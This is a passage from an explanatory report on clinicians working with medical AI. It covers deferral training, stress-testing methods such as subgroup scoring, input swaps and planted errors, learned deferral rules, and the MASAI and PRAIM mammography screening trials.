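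In *Teaching Humans When to Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2022), Mozannar and colleagues proposed using selected examples to teach people when to rely on an AI. An algorithm looks for groups of similar cases where a person should follow the AI or overrule it, and picks a small set of examples to represent them. The trainee solves each example with the AI's help, sees whether the AI was right, and writes down a rule for similar cases. For instance, someone training with an X-ray tool might learn not to rely on it when the patient has a metal implant.

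The method meets all the requirements for learning at once. It gives immediate feedback and brings together rare errors that a doctor might otherwise take years to encounter. In the original experiment, people recruited online answered questions about written passages. Those who learned the right lessons from the examples did better afterwards, but not everyone learned them. The result is encouraging for medicine, but it is weak evidence about experienced clinicians, who have their own habits and know much more about the task.

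Medical schools are starting to combine lessons about AI with practice using it. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students attend a lecture on AI's capabilities and limits, then complete an exercise using a chatbot.

Practice cases in which the AI is always right are a poor introduction to a tool that will sometimes be wrong, because they can teach professionals to trust it too much. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish its credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers gave the correct rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures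 were 79.7% and 19.8%. No group started with a mixture of right and wrong suggestions, so the experiment can't show how much the initial run of correct ones contributed to the drop.

### A log of 100 cases

A new user can build similar experience from her own work. For 100 consecutive cases, she writes down her own answer before looking at the AI's, then records the AI's answer and, once it is known, the outcome. She chooses the case types before she starts so that she isn't tempted to define them to fit a run of lucky results.

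The table shows invented results for a doctor who reads X-rays for fractures, with later scans or follow-up visits as the reference standard.

| Case type | Cases | Doctor right | AI right | Only the doctor right | Only the AI right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist | 20 | 14 | 18 | 1 | 5 |
| Hip | 20 | 16 | 18 | 1 | 3 |
| Ankle | 20 | 18 | 17 | 2 | 1 |
| Elbow | 20 | 16 | 15 | 3 | 2 |
| Children | 20 | 17 | 10 | 8 | 1 |
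| All | 100 | 81 | 78 | 15 | 12 |

Based on the totals, she and the AI seem about equally good, but that doesn't help her decide which to believe when they disagree. The last two columns are more useful because they show how many disagreements each got right. She should probably favor the AI's reading for wrists and her own for children.

Twenty cases are too few to measure accuracy precisely, however. The AI got 18 out of 20 wrists right, or 90%, but its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. Hers, at 14 out of 20, could be anywhere from 46% to 88%. If the two were equally good at wrists, a split at least as uneven as 5 to 1 would still occur about 22% of the time. For the 8-to-1 split on children, the figure is about 4%. She is also looking at five case types, which makes a misleading split in at least one of them more likely.

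From the log, she therefore has a fairly good reason to distrust the AI on children's X-rays but only weak evidence about wrists. If she collected 80 wrist cases and the proportions stayed the same, the split would be 20 to 4, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about once in 650 times.

Colleagues can learn faster by pooling their logs. The AI's record on wrists is the same whoever is using it, so five doctors with 20 wrist cases each have 100 between them. Each doctor only has to track their own accuracy separately. They should also record the cases that never get an outcome, since patients who return for more scans are more likely to have had something wrong. When the vendor updates the model, the doctors need to check whether the old pattern still holds.

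A claims reviewer could keep the same log, sorted by type of service. Appeals would provide outcomes for too few requests, so a second clinician would have to decide the same requests without seeing the reviewer's or the AI's answer.

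## How are an AI system's failures found by testing?

To find failures that don't show up in an AI system's average score, testers score groups of patients separately, change or remove parts of the input, plant errors, and try the system at a new hospital before anyone acts on its output. Hospitals and insurers also need to test their staff together with the AI, because an error does the most harm when the person checking the output fails to catch it. No test can prove that a system has no failures, and results for one version of a model don't carry over to the next.

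### What an average hides

Suppose a model that reads chest X-rays is right 95% of the time overall but only 60% of the time for patients with pacemakers, who make up 4% of cases. Out of 1,000 cases:

| | Cases | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with pacemakers | 40 | 24 | 16 | 60% |
| Everyone else | 960 | 926 | 34 | 96.5% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 95% |

Patients with pacemakers account for 4% of the cases and 32% of the errors. A new version of the model could do even worse for them while its overall accuracy improved. If it were right for 97% of the other patients and 50% of those with pacemakers, its overall accuracy would rise slightly, to 95.1%.

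Small test sets make a model's failures on a subgroup of patients harder to detect. A set of 200 cases would include about eight patients with pacemakers. If the model got five of them right, its true accuracy for that group could be from about 24% to 91%.

### Splitting the results by group

Scoring a model on each group separately is simple when the records show which cases belong to which group, but often they don't. A label such as "pneumonia" can cover mild and severe cases, or patients before and after treatment, and a model may do well on one group and badly on the other. Researchers call this hidden stratification. To find it, someone usually has to go back through the cases and sort them into groups.

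According to the survey *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), some early X-ray models trained to detect pneumonia relied on metal tokens or chest tubes in images from certain hospitals instead of on signs of the disease. A chest tube is a sign that doctors have already started treatment. A model that relies on it will look accurate until testers separately score the patients without tubes, who most need a diagnosis.

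*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) found something similar by splitting questions instead of patients. The audit tested eight open-weight systems, which anyone can download, on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. One of them, MedGemma-27B-text, received the questions without the images and still answered 55.3% correctly, a higher score than two of the systems that received the X-rays.

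The text-only model scored 91.8% on one block of 452 questions and 46.4% on another of 1,400. The correct answer to every question in the smaller block was "yes" because the finding it named was always present, and the model answered "yes" more than 90% of the time across both blocks.

A tester who compares many groups will also find weak spots that aren't real. Out of 20 groups, about one will differ significantly from the rest by chance, so a surprising result needs to be checked on a second sample.

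### Changing what shouldn't matter

Testers can also make two versions of a case that differ only in a detail that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the patient's name, the wording of the complaint or the order of the answer options. If the model's answer changes, at least one of the two answers is wrong, so the tester can detect an error without knowing the correct diagnosis. Changing demographic details requires more care because a patient's age or sex often affects which diagnosis is likely.

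In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) reordered the options in 175 multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians agreed required an image. Without the image, GPT-5's score fell from 66 correct answers to 56. With the image, it rose from 116 to 124, a gain they consider likely to be chance. Reordering seems to have done little harm when the model had the information it needed.

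Total scores can hide instability. A gain of eight correct answers could mean that eight wrong answers became right, or that 24 became right and 16 became wrong. Testers should count the changed answers as well as the correct ones.

The wording of the options can also give away part of the answer. In *MedQA-MM* (2026), a program trained on the answer options alone, with no question or image, beat random guessing on every dataset tested. When the researchers edited a wrong option, models on average chose it more often.

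### Removing what should matter

A model should do no better than guessing on a question about an X-ray if the X-ray is removed. On 175 questions that required an image, GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the image and 37.7% without it, while guessing would score 20%. On a broader set of questions from *JAMA*, removing the images lowered its score only from 86.6% to 82.9%, so a high score on those questions is weak evidence that a model can read images.

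GPT-4o scored 3.4% on the 175 questions without images because it often refused to answer. Those refusals counted as errors, but in a clinic they would have been the right response.

Test results also depend on whether models are told that the image is missing. *Mirage* (Asadi, 2026) reports that leading models given no image still described one in detail, including signs of disease. One model ranked first on a standard chest X-ray benchmark this way. Scores dropped markedly when the instructions told models to guess without an image. A tester who gives that instruction could miss a failure that would occur in a hospital whenever an image did not upload.

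Removing the image can show that a model can answer without it, but not whether the model uses the image when it has one. Lotfinia and colleagues tested this by keeping the question and swapping in another patient's X-ray. A correct answer should have stayed the same if the new X-ray had the same finding, and changed if it had the opposite finding.

| System | Correct answers that changed, same finding | Correct answers that changed, opposite finding |
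|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Image-only classifier | 17.7% | 59.5% |

LLaVA-Med-7B answered yes to every question. Mistral's answers changed about as often when the finding stayed the same as when it changed, so they didn't depend on the finding. The other four systems used the image, but when the X-ray showed the opposite finding, they left about half of their previously correct answers unchanged.

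On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%. All the systems were open-weight, so the results don't show how the leading commercial models would do.

Gu and colleagues ran a similar swap on GPT-5, replacing the images in 40 questions so that a different option became correct. Its score fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They see this as evidence that the model relies on learned links between images and answers. But a model that had only memorized the old answers would have scored close to zero, so GPT-5 must often have followed the new image. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the new images may also have been harder to read.

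### Planting errors and deleting facts

Medical records contain mistakes and gaps, so testers also need to know how a system handles them. They can add a false allergy to a record, or delete a test result, and check whether the system detects the error or gap.

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) used this method to test AI that checks other AI. Many clinics now use AI scribes, which draft a note from the conversation between doctor and patient, and a second language model may then compare the note with the transcript. Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of notes that differed by one planted error. Guessing would score the flawed note lower half the time. Eight versions of the checker did so 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing.

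When a note omits a fact, the checker has no text to examine. The checker detected omissions better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The more sensitive of two such methods still flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, and it also flagged 6.2% of the sound notes. The lead author works for a company that evaluates AI and so has an interest in the problem, but the team released the benchmark so that others can check the result.

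In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians reviewed possible omissions in AI-written summaries of 25 hospital stays. For 24 of the stays, they agreed on at least one clinically meaningful fact that the summary had left out.

Planting good errors for a test is hard. In *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2025), GPT-4 inserted left-right mix-ups correctly in 95% of the intended reports, but some errors about change since an earlier scan in only 57%. In *RadMatch* (2026), the researchers intended every planted error to be clinically significant, but radiologists judged 71% of the invented findings they spotted to be insignificant. Fox and colleagues tried 126 times to delete a fact completely from a note and succeeded only 71 times. Most of the other attempts failed because the fact was still somewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally.

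Clinicians should therefore check the planted errors before a test begins. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) gives a useful rule for false findings: each must be plausible, absent from the original report and serious enough to affect the patient's care.

The errors chosen for a test can also affect how good a system looks. The review *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test in which GPT-4 caught 82.7% of the errors planted in 200 radiology reports, compared with 89.3% for senior radiologists. Those errors included spelling mistakes. *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors* (Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues, 2026) came to a much less favorable conclusion about two later models tested without worked examples.

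### Testing at another hospital

A model that relies on one hospital's metal tokens will lack that cue at a hospital that doesn't use them. But even a model that has learned no shortcuts can be less reliable at a new site. In the earlier screening example, 10% of patients had the disease and half of those flagged were ill. At a hospital where only 2% have it, the same system would flag 18 sick patients and 98 healthy ones in every 1,000, so only about 16% of its flags would be right.

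Some test results do transfer to new data. Lotfinia and colleagues repeated their image swaps on a second collection of X-rays, CheXpert, and every system behaved in the same general way. But when Fox and colleagues moved from their benchmark to notes from commercial scribes, none of their cut-offs for flagging a note still worked, and they had to set new ones. A hospital that buys an AI tool should expect to set new cut-offs using its own cases.

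### Running the system silently

In a silent trial, the AI processes each new patient's data while staff work as usual without seeing its output. The trial includes the late results, odd scanner settings and unclear cases that a curated test set may leave out. Because the output can't influence anyone's diagnosis, researchers can also compare it fairly with the doctors' decisions.

The hospital has to decide beforehand what to do if the hidden output suggests an emergency. For example, a separate doctor could check the urgent flags the same day.

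A related design runs the AI after the doctor has finished. The European Society of Radiology's *AI-assisted double reading system able to identify missed findings on chest radiographs* describes a study in which a commercial system checked 25,104 X-rays from two institutions after radiologists had signed their reports. It helped find clinically relevant misses in about 25 X-rays (0.1%). This design can't reveal findings that both the radiologist and the AI missed. To estimate the number of such findings, someone has to re-read a random sample of the cases where the two agreed.

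### How many clean cases are enough?

If a system fails on a share *p* of cases, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

| Cases with no failures | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |

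A system that passes all 300 test cases could still have a 1% failure rate, which would mean 500 failures a year at a hospital that reads 50,000 scans a year. If the system fails once in the 300 cases, the upper bound on its failure rate rises to about 1.6%.

The rule applies to each group separately. The hospital in the first example would need a random sample of about 7,500 patients to get 300 with pacemakers, so it would do better to search its records for patients who have one. The cases must also be independent, so 300 scans from 30 patients don't count as 300 cases. A case that looks clean may still be a failure if the reference standard can't reveal it.

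### Testing the doctor and the AI together

Suppose an AI drafts radiology reports and 5% of its drafts contain an error. If radiologists catch 60% of those errors, 2% of the signed reports will still contain one, not counting any errors the radiologists add. Testing the AI alone measures only the 5% error rate in the drafts. To measure how many errors radiologists catch, testers can insert known errors into the drafts. The trials of wrong advice described earlier work on the same principle.

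*The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) describes an early study in which three readers reported on 20 chest CT scans by editing either a standard template or a simulated AI draft. The researchers used GPT-4 to insert one to three errors into half the drafts. The median reporting time was 435 seconds with the drafts and 573 seconds with the template. Reports based on the drafts contained an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors, compared with 0.38 for those based on the template, but this difference could be due to chance.

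The study can't show that radiologists reliably catch seeded errors, because the readers completed only 30 reports from AI drafts, and about half of those drafts contained seeded errors. The software also highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, true or false, which would draw attention to invented findings but not to omitted ones. Several of the researchers work for a company that makes radiology AI.

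*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a later, more demanding test, published in *Radiology*. It used 60 mammograms, including 14 on which the AI missed something and 14 on which it raised a false alarm. When the AI had missed something, radiologists reading without it had 32% higher sensitivity than those using it. This comparison shows that the AI's misses made radiologists perform worse, rather than merely failing to help them. However, as in the earlier trials of wrong advice, the AI was wrong unrealistically often, on nearly half the mammograms.

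*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) used commercial software, so the researchers did not have to invent realistic advice. Nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without the software, at least four weeks apart. On half the scans, the software raised at least one false alarm.

Waiting for errors to occur naturally can take much longer. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 AI drafts that found one invented item, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six physicians removed it, and the least experienced one left it in. The audit also found six omissions, but physicians left out the same item 58% of the time when they wrote the same notes by hand, so the omissions don't show a weakness specific to the AI.

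A hospital could combine these designs by mixing a few drafts that contain deliberate errors into many sound ones, with a safeguard that removes any uncaught error before a report goes out. It should count the catches separately for each kind of error. A radiologist who catches all 30 seeded errors of one kind could still have a miss rate of up to about 10% for that kind.

### How senior and junior clinicians checked AICare

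People also find failures by questioning a system as they use it. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (CHI 2026), Zhu, Sui and colleagues studied this with AICare, a system that plots a patient's risk over time, lists the factors behind it and writes a recommendation. Sixteen clinicians in kidney care and obstetrics assessed patients with and without AICare.

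Senior clinicians tended to challenge AICare's logic, while junior ones used it to structure their own analysis. In screen recordings, the seniors inspected points on the risk curve about 3.5 times as often as the juniors. Some challenges exposed problems. One chief physician pointed out that the recommendation flagged digestive disease even though the patient's record showed a value of zero for it.

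The recordings cover only nine senior and three junior clinicians, so the contrast between them is tentative. It is also unclear whether this checking improved their decisions. Among the eight kidney clinicians whose answers the team could score, accuracy rose from 62.5% to 72.5% with AICare, which could easily be due to chance. Seniors appeared to improve and juniors to get worse, but neither change was significant. AICare's prediction model was right on eight of the ten test cases by itself.

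The clinicians' average confidence rose significantly, from 3.29 to 3.71 on a five-point scale. Inspecting a chart may make people more confident whether or not it helps them find mistakes. Planting contradictions in AICare's output would show whether the seniors' habits help them catch more.

### Auditing claims decisions

The same methods work for claims review, where written criteria often make it clear what the answer should be. An auditor could take a request for a spinal scan, make matched copies that each differ in one fact, and submit them all to the system. Suppose the criteria require six weeks of physiotherapy and the original request shows eight:

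| What the auditor changes | What should happen |
|---|---|
| The patient's name or ZIP code | The decision stays the same |
| The order of the pages | The decision stays the same |
| Eight weeks of physiotherapy become two | The system no longer approves the request |
| The physiotherapy notes are missing | The system asks for them |
| Two notes give different numbers of weeks | The request goes to a person |

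The test requests are invented, so no patient loses care if the system fails. The insurer can also place some in its reviewers' ordinary queues with a wrong AI recommendation attached, to see whether the reviewers catch the error.

Matched claims show how a system can fail, but to measure how often it does, an auditor needs independent clinicians to re-review a random sample of real decisions without knowing what the insurer decided or what the AI recommended. The clinicians should see only the documents that were in the file at the time, because otherwise they might disagree with a decision only because they had more information. Having two clinicians review each file would also show how often careful reviewers disagree.

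The auditor should sample approvals and denials separately. If an insurer approved 93,000 requests and denied 7,000, a random sample of 600 would include only about 42 denials. If the auditor draws 300 of each, and the clinicians disagree with 6 approvals and 60 denials, the estimated error rates are 2% and 20%. The estimated rate across all 100,000 decisions would be 3.3%, which would hide the high error rate among denials.

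Re-review also makes appeals more informative. Because patients don't appeal at random, the Medicare Advantage figures for 2023 could show only that between 10% and 98% of denials were wrong. Suppose an auditor re-reviewed 300 of the denials that nobody appealed and found that 15% were wrong. With 12% of denials appealed and 82% of those reversed, the estimate for all denials would be:

0.12 × 82% + 0.88 × 15% ≈ 23%

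Given the sample size, the true figure would probably be between 20% and 27%. This estimate still assumes that every denial reversed on appeal was wrong. To check this, the auditor could mix some appealed denials into the sample and see whether the clinicians agree with the appeal decisions.

### What testing can't show

Testers can look only for failures they have thought of. A model may pass every test for age, sex and scanner type and still fail on patients who take a particular drug. Tests on stored cases also can't show whether patients will do better, which depends on what doctors do with the advice and whether treatment follows in time. People who know they are being tested may also check the AI's advice more carefully than usual.

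After an update, the old test results no longer apply, even if the vendor keeps the product's name. Two versions of a model could both be 95% accurate and fail on entirely different patients. Doctors who had learned to distrust the old version on children's X-rays might then overrule good advice from the new one and trust it where it is weak. Changing a language model's instructions, or the software that prepares its images, can have the same effect. Newer models did better on average in Gu and colleagues' stress tests, but the gains were modest and much of the brittleness remained.

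The hospital can keep its test cases and run them again after each update. If all 300 outputs stay the same, the 3/*n* rule suggests that the update has changed the output on at most about 1% of similar cases, so the old results are still a reasonable guide. If many outputs differ, the hospital has to score the new version from the beginning. Some language models give different answers to the same case between runs, so the hospital should run the old version twice before the update to learn how much variation is normal. It should also keep the cases private so they don't end up in a later model's training data.

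## Which cases should go to the AI, to a person, or to both?

Each case should go to the AI, a person, or both, depending on which is expected to best balance avoiding harmful errors against saving time. A hospital that follows this rule can sometimes do better than its doctors or its AI alone, without anyone having to weigh the AI's advice. The strongest evidence comes from breast screening, where a Swedish trial used AI scores to decide which mammograms needed two radiologists. The radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers. But every mammogram was still read by at least one radiologist, so the trial doesn't show that AI can safely decide cases alone.

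### Four ways to divide the work

| Role of the AI | Who reads the case | If the AI misses a cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | A person who sees the AI's output | The person may find it, but the AI may have reassured them |
| Triage | One person or two, depending on the AI's score | Only one person looks |
| Second reader | One person and the AI, separately | The person may find it, uninfluenced by the AI |
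| Deciding some cases alone | The AI on cases where it is confident, a person on the rest | Nobody looks, if the AI was confident |

Breast-screening programs have tried most of these arrangements. Many in Europe use double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram independently and a consensus meeting settles the doubtful ones. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, reports that in the ScreenTrustCAD study, one radiologist plus an AI detected about as many cancers as two radiologists (ratio 1.04, 95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09), and so did the AI alone (0.98, 0.93 to 1.04). *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that people were still involved, because mammograms that the AI scored above a set risk went to a consensus meeting.

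In Korea's program, where one radiologist reads each mammogram, the AI-STREAM study used AI as an adviser. Radiologists detected 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without it. The review pooled these two studies with the Swedish trial but advised against using the pooled figure because the three studies addressed different questions. A hospital that wants to replace a reader with AI can't rely on a study that used AI as an adviser.

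### The deferral rule

A deferral rule compares two costs for each case:

cost of using the AI = chance the AI is wrong × cost of the error

cost of using a person = chance the person is wrong × cost of the error + cost of the person's time

The case goes to whichever side costs less. Suppose an AI and a doctor could each read the same 1,000 cases, and the AI is confident about 700 of them:

| Cases | Number | AI right | Person right | Better side |
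|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI confident | 700 | 679 | 630 | AI |
| AI unsure | 300 | 241 | 250 | Person |
| All | 1,000 | 920 | 880 | |

If the AI decides the 700 cases and the doctor decides the other 300, together they get 679 + 250 = 929 right. This is complementarity, because the AI alone gets 920 right and the doctor alone gets 880. The doctor also reads only 300 cases instead of 1,000.

The doctor's time may still not be worth the money. On the 300 unsure cases, she makes 50 errors and the AI makes 59, so her readings prevent nine, or one for every 33 readings. If a reading costs $10, each prevented error costs about $333. The hospital should send her those cases only if an error does more than $333 of harm, which is likely for a missed cancer but perhaps not for a minor finding that someone will check again next week.

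Counting all errors equally can lead to the wrong choice between the AI and the doctor. Suppose the AI's 21 errors on the 700 confident cases are all missed diseases, while the doctor would miss 10 diseases and raise 60 false alarms on the same cases. If a missed disease costs $5,000 and a false alarm $200, the AI's errors cost $105,000. The doctor's errors cost $62,000 and her time costs $7,000, so all 700 cases should go to her even though she is less accurate.

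The rule extends to a third choice, a person who sees the AI's output. This choice makes sense when the AI's advice prevents enough errors to justify any extra time. In the American X-ray experiment described earlier, the AI's middling scores made radiologists' judgments worse. Cases with such scores are the ones a hospital would send to a person, so it might do best to hide the AI's output on them.

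### How a system learns where to send cases

The oldest version of the idea charges a fixed price for asking a person and lets the AI answer only when its chance of error is below that price. This ignores how good the person is. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, therefore train a system on past cases that include both the right answer and the expert's answer. When all errors cost the same and time is free, the best rule is to defer if

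probability of the AI's best answer ≤ probability that the expert is right

An AI can learn when to defer to an expert if "defer" is one of the answers it can choose. Training rewards the correct diagnosis on every case and also rewards "defer" on the cases the expert got right. Suppose the AI gives a scan an 80% chance of showing a tumor and a 20% chance of being clear, and the radiologist is right on 90% of scans like it. In a perfectly trained system, "tumor" scores 42% (0.8/1.9), "clear" scores 11% (0.2/1.9) and "defer" scores 47% (0.9/1.9), where 1.9 is the sum of the three probabilities. The system defers because that option has the highest score.

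A hospital could instead train the AI by itself and compare its confidence with the expert's track record afterwards. Mozannar and Sontag show how this can fail when the model is too simple to learn everything. In their example, the expert classifies the larger of two groups perfectly. An AI trained alone does badly on both groups because it is too simple to fit both. Training it to work with the expert lets it leave the larger group to them and concentrate on the smaller one. Their test on chest X-rays used simulated experts.

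CoDoC, which Google DeepMind (2023) presented with Google Research, learns when to accept a diagnostic AI's opinion and when to use the normal clinical process, without changing the AI itself. Its developers reported 25% fewer false positives than double reading in a UK screening program, with the same rate of missed cancers. But the test used what Google DeepMind called a "hypothetical medical setting", so no patient's care depended on it. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist for liver*, a 2025 study, applied a similar approach to liver scarring. Radiologists were better at recognizing cirrhosis and the AI at recognizing early scarring, and the combined system needed 74% to 92% fewer radiologist assessments.

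Researchers have only recently tested learned deferral on images that real radiologists had read. In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) trained a system to choose, for each case, among the AI, a radiologist, and a radiologist with the AI's guidance. On chest X-rays, the system outperformed using any one of these options for every case. It also outperformed a system without the guidance option. The test used existing annotations, so no radiologist worked with the system.

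### Where deferral goes wrong

Deferral does not catch errors the AI makes with high confidence. In the example above, nobody reviews the 700 confident cases, so the 21 errors among them go unnoticed. A doctor who had read those cases would have made more errors of her own, but she might have caught some of the AI's.

A rule that works well at one hospital can work badly at another. Suppose the AI is still confident about 700 cases at a new hospital but gets only 616 of them right, perhaps because the scanners differ. The combined score falls to 866, below the doctor's 880. Since nobody reads those 700 cases, the hospital might not notice the drop unless it has people check a random sample of them.

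The rule can also fail even if the AI's accuracy on each kind of case stays the same. If 600 of 1,000 cases are now difficult, the doctor has twice as many to read, and the combined score falls to 888. A department that cut its staff after the first year's results would then have a backlog.

How a system estimates its uncertainty affects both problems. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, added uncertainty estimates to a deferral system. When diagnosing fluid around the lungs, it deferred 36% of patients instead of 69% for the same F1 score, a measure that reflects both missed cases and false alarms. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) compared learned deferral with simpler measures of uncertainty on eye data, including data unlike the training set. It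 concluded that the simpler measures, which don't depend on having learned one hospital's pattern of cases and experts, may be a promising choice.

*OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a preprint about AI confidence in medicine, points out that deferral can also harm patients with a rare condition if the AI is badly calibrated for it. The preprint cites a 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians who learned that a model had declined to answer missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians with no model. The worked example assumes that the doctor gets 250 of the 300 unsure cases right whether or not she knows the AI was unsure. If knowing this lowers her total to 240, the AI should have kept those cases.

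### The MASAI trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to standard double reading or AI-supported screening. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the AI-supported screening in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. A commercial system, Transpara, gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, which were 7.2% of the total. Radiologists could see the score from the start. On mammograms scoring 8 or more, they could also turn on marks showing suspicious areas, but only after finishing their own reading.

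MASAI therefore tested triage and advice together, and can't show how much each contributed.

| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
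| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The 44.2% cut in readings reported by Hernström and colleagues and the 29% rise in detection are both large, but the main outcome was interval cancers. These are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the interval cancer results in *The Lancet*, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

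The trial was designed to show non-inferiority, meaning that the interval-cancer rate with AI-supported screening was not more than 20% higher than with standard screening, a margin chosen in advance. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), and the trial met its goal because the upper limit was below 1.20. It did not show a reduction, which would have required the whole interval to be below 1.00. The data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

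Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported "fewer missed cancer cases" and 12% fewer interval cancers (82 compared with 93), but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). The university also reported 27% fewer interval cancers of aggressive subtypes, a comparison that Gommers and colleagues present only as descriptive.

The improvement in sensitivity is statistically significant (p = 0.031). Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers. With AI it is 338 ÷ (338 + 82), or 80.5%. About two-thirds of the improvement comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, and the rest from the 11 fewer interval cancers. But finding the extra cancers would raise sensitivity even if some of them would never have harmed the women.

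The two groups were randomly assigned and almost equal in size, so they should have had about the same number of cancers, yet doctors found 420 in one and 355 in the other. Chance may explain part of the gap. The rest must be cancers that would have appeared later, which screening is meant to catch early, or cancers that would never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade in situ cancers, the ones most likely to be harmless, with three in each group. But the lowest-grade invasive cancers rose from 67 to 100. The next screening round should help distinguish these possibilities, because earlier detection ought to leave fewer advanced cancers to find.

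MASAI is strong evidence for using this system in this way in Sweden, where Lund University reports that many regions have started to adopt AI-supported screening. It is weaker evidence elsewhere. The trial used one AI product, one make of mammography machine and 16 radiologists, nearly all with more than five years' screening experience. It did not record race or ethnicity. Swedish radiologists recall few women for further tests by international standards, so AI might affect false alarms differently in a program with more recalls. Where one radiologist already reads each mammogram, as in Korea, the trial's main saving isn't available.

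### What Germany adds

In the PRAIM study, 119 radiologists at 12 German screening sites chose, for each mammogram, whether to use an AI-supported viewer (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). The study covered 461,818 women and five makes of mammography machine. The AI tagged 57% of mammograms as normal. It also had a "safety net" that alerted radiologists when they cleared a mammogram the AI had rated highly suspicious, and showed them where to look again. The radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 of these alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

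After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when they used AI and 5.7 when they didn't, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled about the same share of women either way.

The adjustment matters a great deal. Some radiologists read the mammograms tagged normal in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, which moved cancers into the comparison group. The unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0, only about 8% apart. Eisemann and colleagues changed their analysis plan when they learned of the problem, and their checks support the correction they chose. Still, a randomized trial would have prevented the choices they had to correct for. Some of the authors also worked for Vara, the company that makes the AI.

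PRAIM also gives the best indication of what might happen if nobody read the mammograms that the AI tags as normal. In a simulation, this removed 56.7% of readings and 15% of recalls, while detection stayed 16.7% above the rate without AI. Reading time would fall by a smaller percentage than the number of readings. Radiologists using the AI viewer spent an average of 39 seconds on mammograms tagged normal and 67 seconds on the others, so those tagged normal took up about 46% of their reading time.

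Human readers found 45 cancers that the AI had called normal among 262,055 women. This took two readings per woman at 39 seconds each, or about 5,700 hours in total and 126 hours per cancer, and 3,067 women were called back. Under the deferral rule, a screening program that is short of radiologists could reasonably use those hours elsewhere. But the AI may have missed more than 45 cancers, because the study had not yet followed the women long enough to count those that both the AI and the radiologists overlooked.

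### Should radiologists and AI have separate jobs?

According to RSNA, Rajpurkar and Topol describe three ways to separate the roles of AI and radiologists. The AI can work first, for example by preparing the patient's history before the radiologist reads the scan. The radiologist can work first and leave the report to the AI. Or the hospital can send some cases to the AI, some to a radiologist and some to both. A trauma center might have the AI go first overnight and the radiologist go first when teaching residents.

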